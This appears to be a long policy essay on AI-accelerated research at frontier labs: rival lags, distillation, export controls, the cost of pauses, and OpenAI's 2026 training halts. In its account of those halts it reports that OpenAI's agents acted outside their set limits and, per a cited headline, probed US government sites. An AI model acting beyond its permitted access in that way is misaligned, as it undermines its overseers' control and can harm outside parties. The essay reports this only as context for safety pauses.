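| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose the direction |
| AI subversion incidents, reviews of past oversight, and lists of what AI may do without permission | How well people still control the research |

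Companies already have most of the data on headcount and computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Data on research compute would help most now. At METR's main estimate, it could show whether the multiplier is closer to 1.4 or 1.8.

Better studies of individual researchers would take more effort. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, to keep developers from dropping out or withholding tasks. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks. METR has also examined 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's Claude Code sessions as a possible substitute for trials. A company could have randomly chosen teams work without AI for a few weeks, though it would lose some progress. Even that would not show how much AI speeds up the whole company when every team competes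 for the same chips. To measure that, METR would need to repeat its assessment at a second developer, preferably one whose use of AI has grown at a different rate from its supply of chips.

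## Estimating how fast rivals catch up

METR measured only Anthropic's speed, which is enough to estimate how much progress Anthropic would give up by pausing. The effect on its lead also depends on how fast rivals make the same progress. For most of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones on public tests. The lag did not grow steadily as automation spread. But the tests leave out unreleased models, and followers are only now reaching the capability levels at which AI began to speed up the leaders' research.

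### What speeds up a follower and what slows it down

The table starts from the earlier example of a three-month lead, with both developers running at a multiplier of 5. The follower has to make 15 months of progress at the old pace, which takes it three months. Each row changes one part of this example. The sizes of the changes are assumptions, chosen to make the channels comparable. The last two rows treat all progress as software progress and use Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for research compute.

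| Change | Follower's average speed over the gap | Time to reach the leader's present position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 months |
| Published methods cover a fifth of the gap | 6.3 | 2.4 months |
| Using the leader's released model speeds up the follower's research by a fifth | 6 | 2.5 months |
| Distillation cuts the computing power needed to a third | 8.1 | 1.9 months |
| The follower steals a model that the leader finished a month ago | 15 | 1 month |
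| The leader withholds its best model, and the follower's research slows by a fifth | 4 | 3.8 months |
| The follower has a third of the leader's research chips | 3.1 | 4.9 months |
| The leader spends its revenue on chips, and the follower's third becomes a sixth | 2.2 | 6.7 months |

A follower that copies a published method skips the research needed to find it, but still needs time to train a model with it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of fast copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute. But if a new training run takes three months, as in the essay's example, a follower that only copies what the leader has released stays at least three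 months behind. The leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes its models.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so it passes on abilities as well as ideas. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold saving equals 5.7 months of progress at the old pace, enough to erase a three-month lead if both developers are running at that pace. At a multiplier of 5, the same saving shortens the lead by only a little over a month. Distillation therefore takes fewer months off a lead as research gets faster, unless the savings grow as well.

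Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller models learn less from the same outputs. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. To match the leader's reasoning, a follower probably also needs to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

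Theft brings the follower straight to the level of the stolen model. In the example, this saves two months of calendar time at any multiplier. The follower still needs chips to run many copies and the leader's training methods to build the next model. IFP, an American think tank, wants government agencies to agree on guidelines for securing model weights and test them in a government facility.

A leader can prevent rivals from renting or distilling its best model by not releasing it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view in 2025, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Many said that a release would help competitors, or that companies would rather spend scarce chips on their own research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing power might produce research that would otherwise cost $1 million in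 salaries. The most common reason for expecting release was that companies need revenue and investors.

The leader spends that revenue on chips, which could make its lead compound. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. Anthropic had already spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. But selling the model also lets rivals use and distil it, so the leader can't have the full benefit of secrecy and revenue at once.

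### Lags from 2023 to late 2026

The closest rival to a leading American company is usually another American company. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index in August 2025, and Anthropic reached that level three and a half months later with Opus 4.5. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3 and 155.9. Google released one that scored 156.6 two weeks later, and Meta matched Anthropic's February score in April. The index can't reliably separate scores this close, because the 90% interval for each is about ten points wide. A company that paused for three months could easily lose its lead to a domestic rival long before a Chinese one caught up.

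Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and counted the time since the American frontier was last at that level. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The lag for open-weight models is similar, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four between January and May 2026. For the four-month figure, an open model has caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Open models scored eight points lower on average. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since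 September 2024, so eight points is almost seven months of progress.

Two governments also run their own tests. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, some of them private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models in mathematics but scored 42% on a private software-engineering test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

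Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag only in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on short tasks but nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The longer figure may be the better guide to automated research, which also requires long stretches of independent work, although AISI had fewer long tests and considers them weaker evidence.

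Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, then beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest public models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as resetting the race overnight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) showed that the estimated gap depends heavily on the index used. Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agents and short coding tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind according to a preliminary score on Epoch AI's broader index. By October, the best open model was six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

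| Comparison | Period or release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open behind closed models, Epoch AI | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open behind closed models, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | June 2026 | 6 months |
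| Open models on hacking, AISI | April–June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3, scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Open models on hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

All of these figures measure past lags. The time rivals will need to match a company's current best model, which limits how long the company can pause, could be longer. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take 11 months from April 2026 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is roughly twice the past lag, partly because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the previous trend.

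### Did automation widen the lags?

If automation had already made leads compound, the lags in the table should have grown through 2026. Epoch AI's average lag for open models grew by a month, but AISI's shrank, and the figures for individual models show no clear trend.

Cloutier and colleagues think the lags are shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each. Matching GPT-3.5 Turbo took until July 2024, and matching OpenAI's first reasoning model took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, so the time has roughly halved with each era. Three eras are too few to establish a firm trend, though, and each figure depends on the choice of starting model and benchmarks. Halving the time to match an early model also doesn't halve the lag behind the newest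 ones, because closed models keep improving in the meantime. By the time Kimi K2.6 had matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Lags also reflect changes in the leader's speed only after a delay. When a follower reaches a level that the leader passed six months ago, the lag reflects the leader's speed only up to the time it passed that level. Anthropic's use of AI for research with little supervision rose mostly between March and August 2026. If that made its research much faster, the effect will appear in the lags only as followers reach the levels that Anthropic reached in those months. The lags measured up to the summer therefore provide little evidence about whether the acceleration has lengthened the lead.

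Measurements of the frontier's own speed also disagree. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, whereas Anthropic's suggested a new and steeper trend. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was gaining 25 index points a year, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. If those rates last, Anthropic will pull further ahead of both its American and Chinese rivals. But without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figure falls to 18, so a single model accounts for most of its advantage over Z.ai.

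### What unreleased models hide

Comparisons of public models also miss progress that developers haven't yet released, as with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, when the best public model scored 156.6 on Epoch AI's index. scaling01 roughly estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, the difference is almost four months of progress, though the staff may have had an earlier version than the one Anthropic announced in April. OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4 two months after Anthropic's staff got access, and had presumably used it internally for some time, so Anthropic's hidden lead over OpenAI was probably much shorter than four months.

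In general, a comparison of release dates understates the leader's lead by

hidden lead = leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If the leader holds a finished model for four months before release and the follower holds its own for one, a five-month gap between releases means the follower is eight months behind. If both wait equally long, the gap between releases equals the actual lag. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing adds about a month to American companies' release delay.

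Cloutier and colleagues answer that delays between training and release are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, it took 114 days to release Fable 5, the public model based on it. The delay was shorter in the second case, which would make the true lag shrink even faster than the lag measured from public releases. But these are only two models, and the comparison would miss a company's best research model if the company decided never to release it.

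Lags measured from public releases are therefore most useful for judging followers that publish quickly, such as the open-weight developers. They are poor evidence about the gap between two companies that both withhold their best models, which is the gap that matters most to an American leader.

### Distillation and chips in 2026

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. The Decoder reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web (2026) reported that three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September, calling the practice "industrial-scale". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an American official who said Washington sees distillation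 as the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who said it was one factor among several.

Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models at front-end coding, but a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it well below the best American models at hacking. It took full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Distillation would produce this pattern, because a follower can distil only what the leader's public model will do, and American companies restrict help with hacking. Moonshot could also have produced it by training mainly on coding. If distillation is the main cause, the forward-looking lead is longer than the public lags suggest.

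The other dispute concerns advanced chips, which Chinese developers had been renting in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad.

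Moonshot's expectation of a doubling, as reported, is consistent with two outcomes for the lead. Moonshot might release half as often but make twice as much progress each time. Its newest model would then be older on average, by about three months if the interval goes from six months to twelve, but the lead would not keep growing. Or each release might bring only as much progress as before, which would halve Moonshot's speed. If the leader kept its pace, Moonshot would then need two months to make the progress the leader makes in one, and would fall another month behind for each month of the leader's progress.

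Epoch AI argued in April that the lag in capability had stayed about the same because the overall difference in compute probably had too. It expected export controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Chinese companies could still smuggle chips, rent them elsewhere or eventually buy better Chinese ones.

### Theories of leads that grow and leads that shrink

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a follower in a patent race may give up even when it is only slightly behind. This happens when the follower can advance only one step at a time and the leader is moving just as fast, so the follower expects to lose and stops spending. It has a reason to stay in if a single discovery could put it ahead. Harris and Vickers found in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that the leader makes more effort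 than the follower and that both try hardest when they are close together, so a lead tends to grow even when the two are equally able.

Unlike in a patent race, followers in AI can earn money without winning. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer that sells a somewhat weaker model at a small fraction of the price has income to stay in the race. It also has some chance of jumping ahead through a discovery such as reasoning models.

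The best-known argument that a modest lead in AI could become decisive is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019). It accepts Christiano's picture of AI progress as resembling the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster and with no sudden jump. Kokotajlo reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have dominated them. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are common, so Kokotajlo thought it at least 30% likely that some project would be in a position to dominate.

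Many replies objected that the leader could not keep its lead for long enough. Kokotajlo later decided that the argument was wrong for a more basic reason. A 2021 review of the post explains that the argument rested on confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten a month, the leader is ten months ahead. If AI lets the rival find 100 a month, the same 100 ideas put the leader only one month ahead.

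Whether the lead in time shrinks depends on how many of the new ideas developers keep secret. If every developer keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's stock of private ideas grows as research accelerates, and a three-month lead stays at three months. If nearly all ideas are public, every developer speeds up but the leader's private stock hardly grows, so the lead gets shorter. This correction doesn't affect Kokotajlo's other claim, that a shorter lead can be worth more when research is fast. But a leader can't assume that its three-month lead will still be three months when research runs ten times as fast.

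Today's frontier is somewhere between these cases. The leading American companies keep much of their software secret, but their staff change employers, and rivals can see from their products what is possible. Rivals cannot copy chips the way they copy ideas, so this correction applies less when more of the leader's speed comes from having more chips rather than from knowing more.

### Testing for a compounding lead

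A developer can tell these cases apart by dividing the time the follower takes to cross each stretch of capability by the time the leader took. The ratio stays near 1 if the lead is constant, and a steady ratio above 1 means only that the follower is slower. A compounding lead requires the ratio to rise as the lead gets longer.

Epoch AI's published scores, with scaling01's preliminary figure for Kimi K3, allow a rough version of this test for the United States and China.

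| Score | First American model | First Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | o3, April 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 3.3 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| 155 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 months |

American developers took 3.7 months to go from 145 to 150 on the index, and Chinese developers took 8.8 months, or 2.4 times as long. From 150 to 155, the Americans took 6.0 months and the Chinese 2.9, about half as long. The American lead therefore grew by about five months and then shrank by about three, whereas a compounding lead would have kept growing. But one index point corresponds to about 26 days at the frontier's usual pace, and the scores are uncertain by several points, so these ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

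The next period is more interesting because it includes the months when Anthropic's use of AI grew fastest. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scores about 161, on 7 April 2026. If the first Chinese model to score 160 comes after 19 December, the lag will be longer than any in the table. Under scaling01's central projection, the lag would be 11 months.

Even that would not establish that automation was the cause, because the chip rule took effect during the same period. The rule does not restrict followers outside China, such as Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, so they can serve as a comparison. If they also take longer than Anthropic did to cover each new stretch of progress, automation or compute is a likelier explanation than export controls. The rule is the likelier explanation if only the Chinese developers fall behind. The test would work better with the dates when companies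 finished training their models than with release dates, but only the companies have those dates.

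## Working out what a pause actually stops

The calculations so far assume that the leader makes no progress during a pause. In practice, a company that pauses stops only some of its work, and it can move idle chips and staff to other projects. OpenAI halted parts of its research in July and September 2026. It also restricted its most capable models in August and published figures on where computing power went afterwards. Most of it went to research on other models.

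### Four ways to interrupt the loop

In each turn of the feedback loop, researchers use their best model to find improvements, and a large training run builds those improvements into a new base model. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then makes the base model good at long tasks such as research, and the researchers start using it. The cost of stopping one of these steps, measured in progress at the old pace, is

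net cost = direct loss + late-model loss − shifted work − catch-up

direct loss = length of halt × company's pace × share of research stopped

late-model loss = delay to the next model × extra pace that model would bring

Shifted work is the progress that the freed chips and staff make elsewhere. Catch-up is the lost progress the company recovers after resuming, up to the date the estimate covers.

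If a company pauses only its large training runs, its researchers keep using their best model and testing ideas in small experiments. AI still speeds up their research, but the speed-up stops growing because they don't get a better model. The delayed run can use everything they learned in the meantime. If no run was due to start during the pause, the company may lose almost nothing.

If a pause stops reinforcement learning, the company can still train better base models, but it can't turn them into better research agents. Its staff can prepare more training tasks and test methods on smaller models, but they can't do the training in advance, because a model has to learn from one round of attempts before it makes the next.

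A ban on using the best model for research weakens the loop immediately, because research slows to the pace an older model allows. Training continues, so the next model arrives roughly on time but with fewer improvements. During the ban, the company accumulates little except a list of projects for the better model.

Only a halt to all capability research completely stops the feedback loop in automated AI research. During such a halt, staff can still think of ideas but can't test them. New chips keep arriving, and safety work in the meantime may make later training more reliable.

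Suppose a company's best model lets it progress at twice the old pace. Its previous model would allow 1.7 times the old pace, and it expects the next to allow 2.4 times. The table shows how much progress the company would lose by halting each part of its work for six weeks, before any catch-up. The shares of research stopped are guesses that already account for shifted work.

| What stops for six weeks | Share of research stopped | Direct loss | Late-model loss | Total, in old-pace months |
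|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Use of the best model in research | 15% | 0.45 | none | 0.45 |
| All capability research | 100% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

On these assumptions, the six-week pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November sets it back by about 1.2 months of progress at the old pace. Its 14-day ban on using each new model for capability research sets it back by about six days of progress at that pace.

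The loss from a late model grows as automation advances. If the next model would raise research from 5 to 10 times the old pace, a company that gets it six weeks late would lose 7.5 months of progress at the old pace, even if every small experiment continues. Delaying the training run could then lose the company about as much progress as finishing the model on time and leaving it unused for six weeks.

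### Saving ideas and chips for later

A company can use ideas from a pause after it ends, but only as many as it has the chips to test. Anthropic's staff already produce more ideas than the company can pursue, so a longer list would help mainly by giving them better ones to choose from. Some ideas that work in small experiments will fail in a large run. A paused leader can also adopt methods that its rivals publish during the pause, which it would otherwise have had to find itself.

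A company can't save unused computing time for later, but it does gain the chips that arrive while it waits. If its supply of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it has 19% more after six weeks. A training run that would have taken three months on the original chips takes about two and a half on the larger supply, so it finishes one month late instead of six weeks late. In the first row of the table, that would cut the late-model loss from 0.6 to 0.4 months.

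This catch-up brings one model closer to its original date by taking new chips from other work. Without the halt, the company would have used those chips for experiments or for a later model.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted work both times because its AI agents had acted outside the limits it had set, and it wanted stronger safeguards before resuming.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down its container service, which provides closed environments for models to run code in during training. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. OpenAI reported that computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

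Other restrictions lasted longer than the two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. Safety and alignment work had priority. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work with Astra, its most capable class of models. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

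Press coverage sometimes made the halt sound broader than it was. Forlini (2026) reported in the first sentence that only some aspects of training had stopped, but the headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, left this out. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety.

The September halt covered more. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's decision to stop all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Research agents need tools to run code, so the halt interrupted several steps of the loop. It did not cover work on less capable models.

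OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the full halt may have been shorter. OpenAI first stopped a single training run and later decided to stop the rest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places that decision around 25 September, which would mean the full halt lasted about six days instead of eleven.

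### Where the computing power went

The published data on shifted work come from the period between the two halts. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted Astra after early evidence that the model's hacking abilities might reach the critical level in the company's safety framework. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to the Astra class fell a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other classes rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

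These three figures are enough to work out the proportions. Let A be Astra's allocation before the change and B that of the other classes:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

For every 100 units originally allocated, Astra's allocation fell from 25.5 to 10.4 while that of the other classes rose from 74.5 to 87.3, so the total fell by only about 2%.

In July, OpenAI shut down a service that much of its reinforcement learning relied on, and computing power for that work dropped sharply. In August, by contrast, teams that couldn't use Astra still had other models to train and a working system to train them on. The 85% figure is therefore evidence about restricting one class of models. A company that stopped everything would have nowhere to move the work.

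The figures show that the safety restriction barely reduced OpenAI's total computing. But OpenAI's aim was to move Astra into more secure environments, which it could do without reducing the total. The figures therefore don't show whether the restriction achieved its aim, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats them as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

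An 85% offset in computing power does not imply an 85% offset in progress, because experiments on a weaker model may reveal less about how to improve the best one. The figures cover only certain reinforcement learning workloads, and July's disruption had already lowered the starting level. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of Astra's computing power had gone to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, so some chips may have moved from safety testing to ordinary research. If so, the restriction could have freed resources for capability work on other models.

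August's record number of experiments per researcher is consistent with staff having kept working on whatever the rules allowed, though it also had other causes. When staff shift to permitted work, the company loses less from a pause, but the pause also slows research less. OpenAI argues that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with the computing power that new controls free up.

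### An estimate for each halt

OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of its overall pace, so the estimates below assume 1.5 times the old pace, with the next model adding 0.2. They also assume that the two-week halt stopped 30% of its research and the September halt stopped 80%. For both halts, they assume that half of the freed computing power goes to other work, where it is half as productive, and that the company then recovers a fifth of the remaining loss.

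For the week after 7 August, the estimate uses OpenAI's 85% offset and again assumes that the shifted work was half as productive. It also assumes that reinforcement learning makes up 30% of research and that the restrictions did not delay the next model.

| Old-pace days | Direct loss | Late-model loss | Shifted work | Catch-up | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt to reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 2.8 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 6.0 |
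| Week after the 7 August restrictions | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| September halt, 11 days | 13.2 | 2.2 | −3.3 | −2.4 | 9.7 |
| September halt, if 6 days | 7.2 | 1.2 | −1.8 | −1.3 | 5.3 |

With the longer September halt, the total loss is about 16 old-pace days, or 11 days at OpenAI's assumed pace. Without any shifted work or catch-up, the loss would be 17 days at OpenAI's assumed pace. The figure for early August is small largely because the calculation gives all chips equal value. Even if Astra accounted for everything useful in reinforcement learning and the shifted work achieved nothing, the loss that week would have been less than two old-pace days.

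The true total is probably higher, because the table leaves out the work that was still on hold in mid-August. If the largest reinforcement learning run started a month late instead of two weeks, and the next model was delayed by the same amount, the loss from the late model would rise by about three days. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, but did not say how much progress it lost.

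OpenAI's executives have also described the cost in general terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thinks the shift in focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay in November called *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the essay describes the company's pause as having a competitive cost.

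Safeguards introduced with a halt can keep slowing research after it ends. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't charge customers for it. If the monitored work makes up half of research computing, the overhead leaves about 9% less computing power for research, which slows software progress by about 4% under Greenblatt's exponents. If software accounts for half of AI progress, OpenAI loses nearly eight days of progress a year, compared with the estimated four or so days lost to the two-week halt. That yearly loss comes from the safeguards, though, which the company could have introduced without pausing.

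### Why longer halts may differ

A two-week halt is short compared with the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. It can delay the next model, but it ends before anyone can see how much that delay slows later research. A six-month halt could cover the whole period in which the company would have trained a model and begun to use it.

Shifted work probably becomes less useful too. Teams that lose access to the best model can first turn to neglected experiments on other models, but they eventually run out of good experiments. Suppose shifted work starts out half as productive as the original work and its productivity halves every month. It would then average 42% of the original productivity over two weeks and 12% over six months. OpenAI's data cover only the first week after a restriction, so they can't show how quickly this decline happens.

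A longer pause could make it easier or harder for the leader to catch up afterward. The leader gets more chips, but ideas that it can't test at full scale become less reliable as they accumulate. Rivals also have more time to win customers, hire staff, and find the ideas that the leader has saved up.

AI also played a limited role in at least one important area of OpenAI's research in 2026, pretraining. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that pretraining progress had sped up that year, mostly because of long-running research and computing power. According to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, AI automation accounted for a smaller part. Pachocki expects that AI may contribute a series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. If it does, a halt after that would interrupt much more of the feedback from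 AI into AI research than the 2026 halts did.

Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Future pauses could provide better data if OpenAI tracked the same workloads for months before and after each one.

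### Could outsiders see a lost position?

OpenAI did not visibly fall behind after the summer halt. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after restricting the model. Within days, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Neither event rules out a delay, because OpenAI might have reached both milestones sooner without the halt.

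Benchmarks are too imprecise to detect a loss of this size. At OpenAI's rate of improvement of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, 11 lost days would lower its score by about 0.4 points, far less than the ten-point interval around a single score.

Another possible measure is log-perplexity, which shows how well a base model predicts text; lower scores are better. OpenAI published its internal measurements in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's acknowledgement that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The score fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 by GPT-6, about three and a half years later. At that average rate, 11 days of progress lowers the score by 0.001. The measure would not capture most of the direct effect of the July halt, because reinforcement learning comes after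 the base model.

Comparisons with Anthropic are harder still. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word. This gives them lower perplexity per piece, so they look more advanced than they would on a comparable scale. Anthropic was a useful comparison for a time because it said in August that it did not need to slow down, but its own restrictions from November onwards make later differences harder to interpret.

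A gap between OpenAI and Anthropic could come from decisions made long before the halts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* quotes Altman admitting that on pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be". OpenAI's pretraining also progressed faster in 2026, so a comparison between the start and end of the year could hide a loss from the halts.

OpenAI's own schedules would provide a more direct test. For each large run, the company could measure the delay by comparing the start and finish dates planned before 20 July with the actual ones. It could then count the improvements its teams added during the delay to see how much of that time it had put to use.

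## Choosing when a pause should take effect

OpenAI's unplanned halts in 2026 followed incidents in which its agents had acted outside their limits. A developer that plans a pause could start it at one of three points: before AI does much of its research, once AI does a substantial share, or after AI can do most safety research (making AI systems behave as people intend and checking that they do). By the third point, AI can probably do most capability research as well.

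### The break-even rule

Waiting makes sense only if the benefit of a month's pause rises more than its cost. For a developer that can afford to give up only a fixed amount, a later pause is better when

benefit per month later ÷ benefit per month now > cost per month later ÷ cost per month now

The cost of a pause depends on what the developer is short of. If its follower is on the same path at the same speed, a one-month pause uses up one month of calendar lead whenever it happens. The cost is then the same for an earlier or later pause (a cost ratio of 1), so the developer should wait if waiting increases the benefit at all.

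A pause of a given length gives up more progress as AI research becomes more automated. Before automation, a one-month pause gives up one month of progress. At Anthropic's speed in autumn 2026, it gives up about two months of progress at the pre-automation pace, and just after full automation it gives up about four, by Forethought's median estimate. On that measure, waiting until just after full automation instead of pausing before automation is justified only if the benefit of the pause grows about fourfold.

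The table compares a developer that can give up 12 months of progress at the pre-automation pace with one that can give up three months of lead. The benefit figures are invented, and a one-month pause before automation has a benefit of 1.

| | Before automation | Substantial automation | AI does most safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per month, modest rise | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Benefit per month, steep rise | 1 | 3 | 6 |
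| **Can give up 12 old-pace months** | | | |
| Length of pause | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Total benefit, modest rise | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Total benefit, steep rise | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| **Can give up 3 months of lead** | | | |
| Length of pause | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total benefit, modest rise | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Total benefit, steep rise | 3 | 9 | 18 |

When the benefit rises modestly, a developer should pause early if it is short of progress and late if it is short of lead. A company with a rival close behind is usually short of lead.

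These figures cover progress only up to the end of the pause. An early pause also postpones automation, so in the long run, each month of an early pause causes less delay mainly because new chips arrive in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that starts a year later delays the final milestone 1.8 times as long, so the benefit of pausing would have to grow by the same factor to justify waiting that year.

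The developer may also fail to go through with a late pause. In the steep case, a developer with 12 old-pace months to spend gets a benefit of 18 by waiting and 12 by pausing early. If the chance that it will go through with the late pause is below two thirds, the early pause has the higher expected benefit.

### The case for pausing early

A developer that pauses early can still see what is happening. METR needed eleven weeks to assess how fast Anthropic was progressing. Just after full automation, a company would make about as much progress in that time as it used to make in ten months, so an outside assessment would be out of date by the time it was finished.

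A developer that waits for the right moment to pause may also miss it. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August forecast gave Anthropic's autumn acceleration a very low probability. A company that relied on that forecast and planned to stop just short of that speed would have gone past it.

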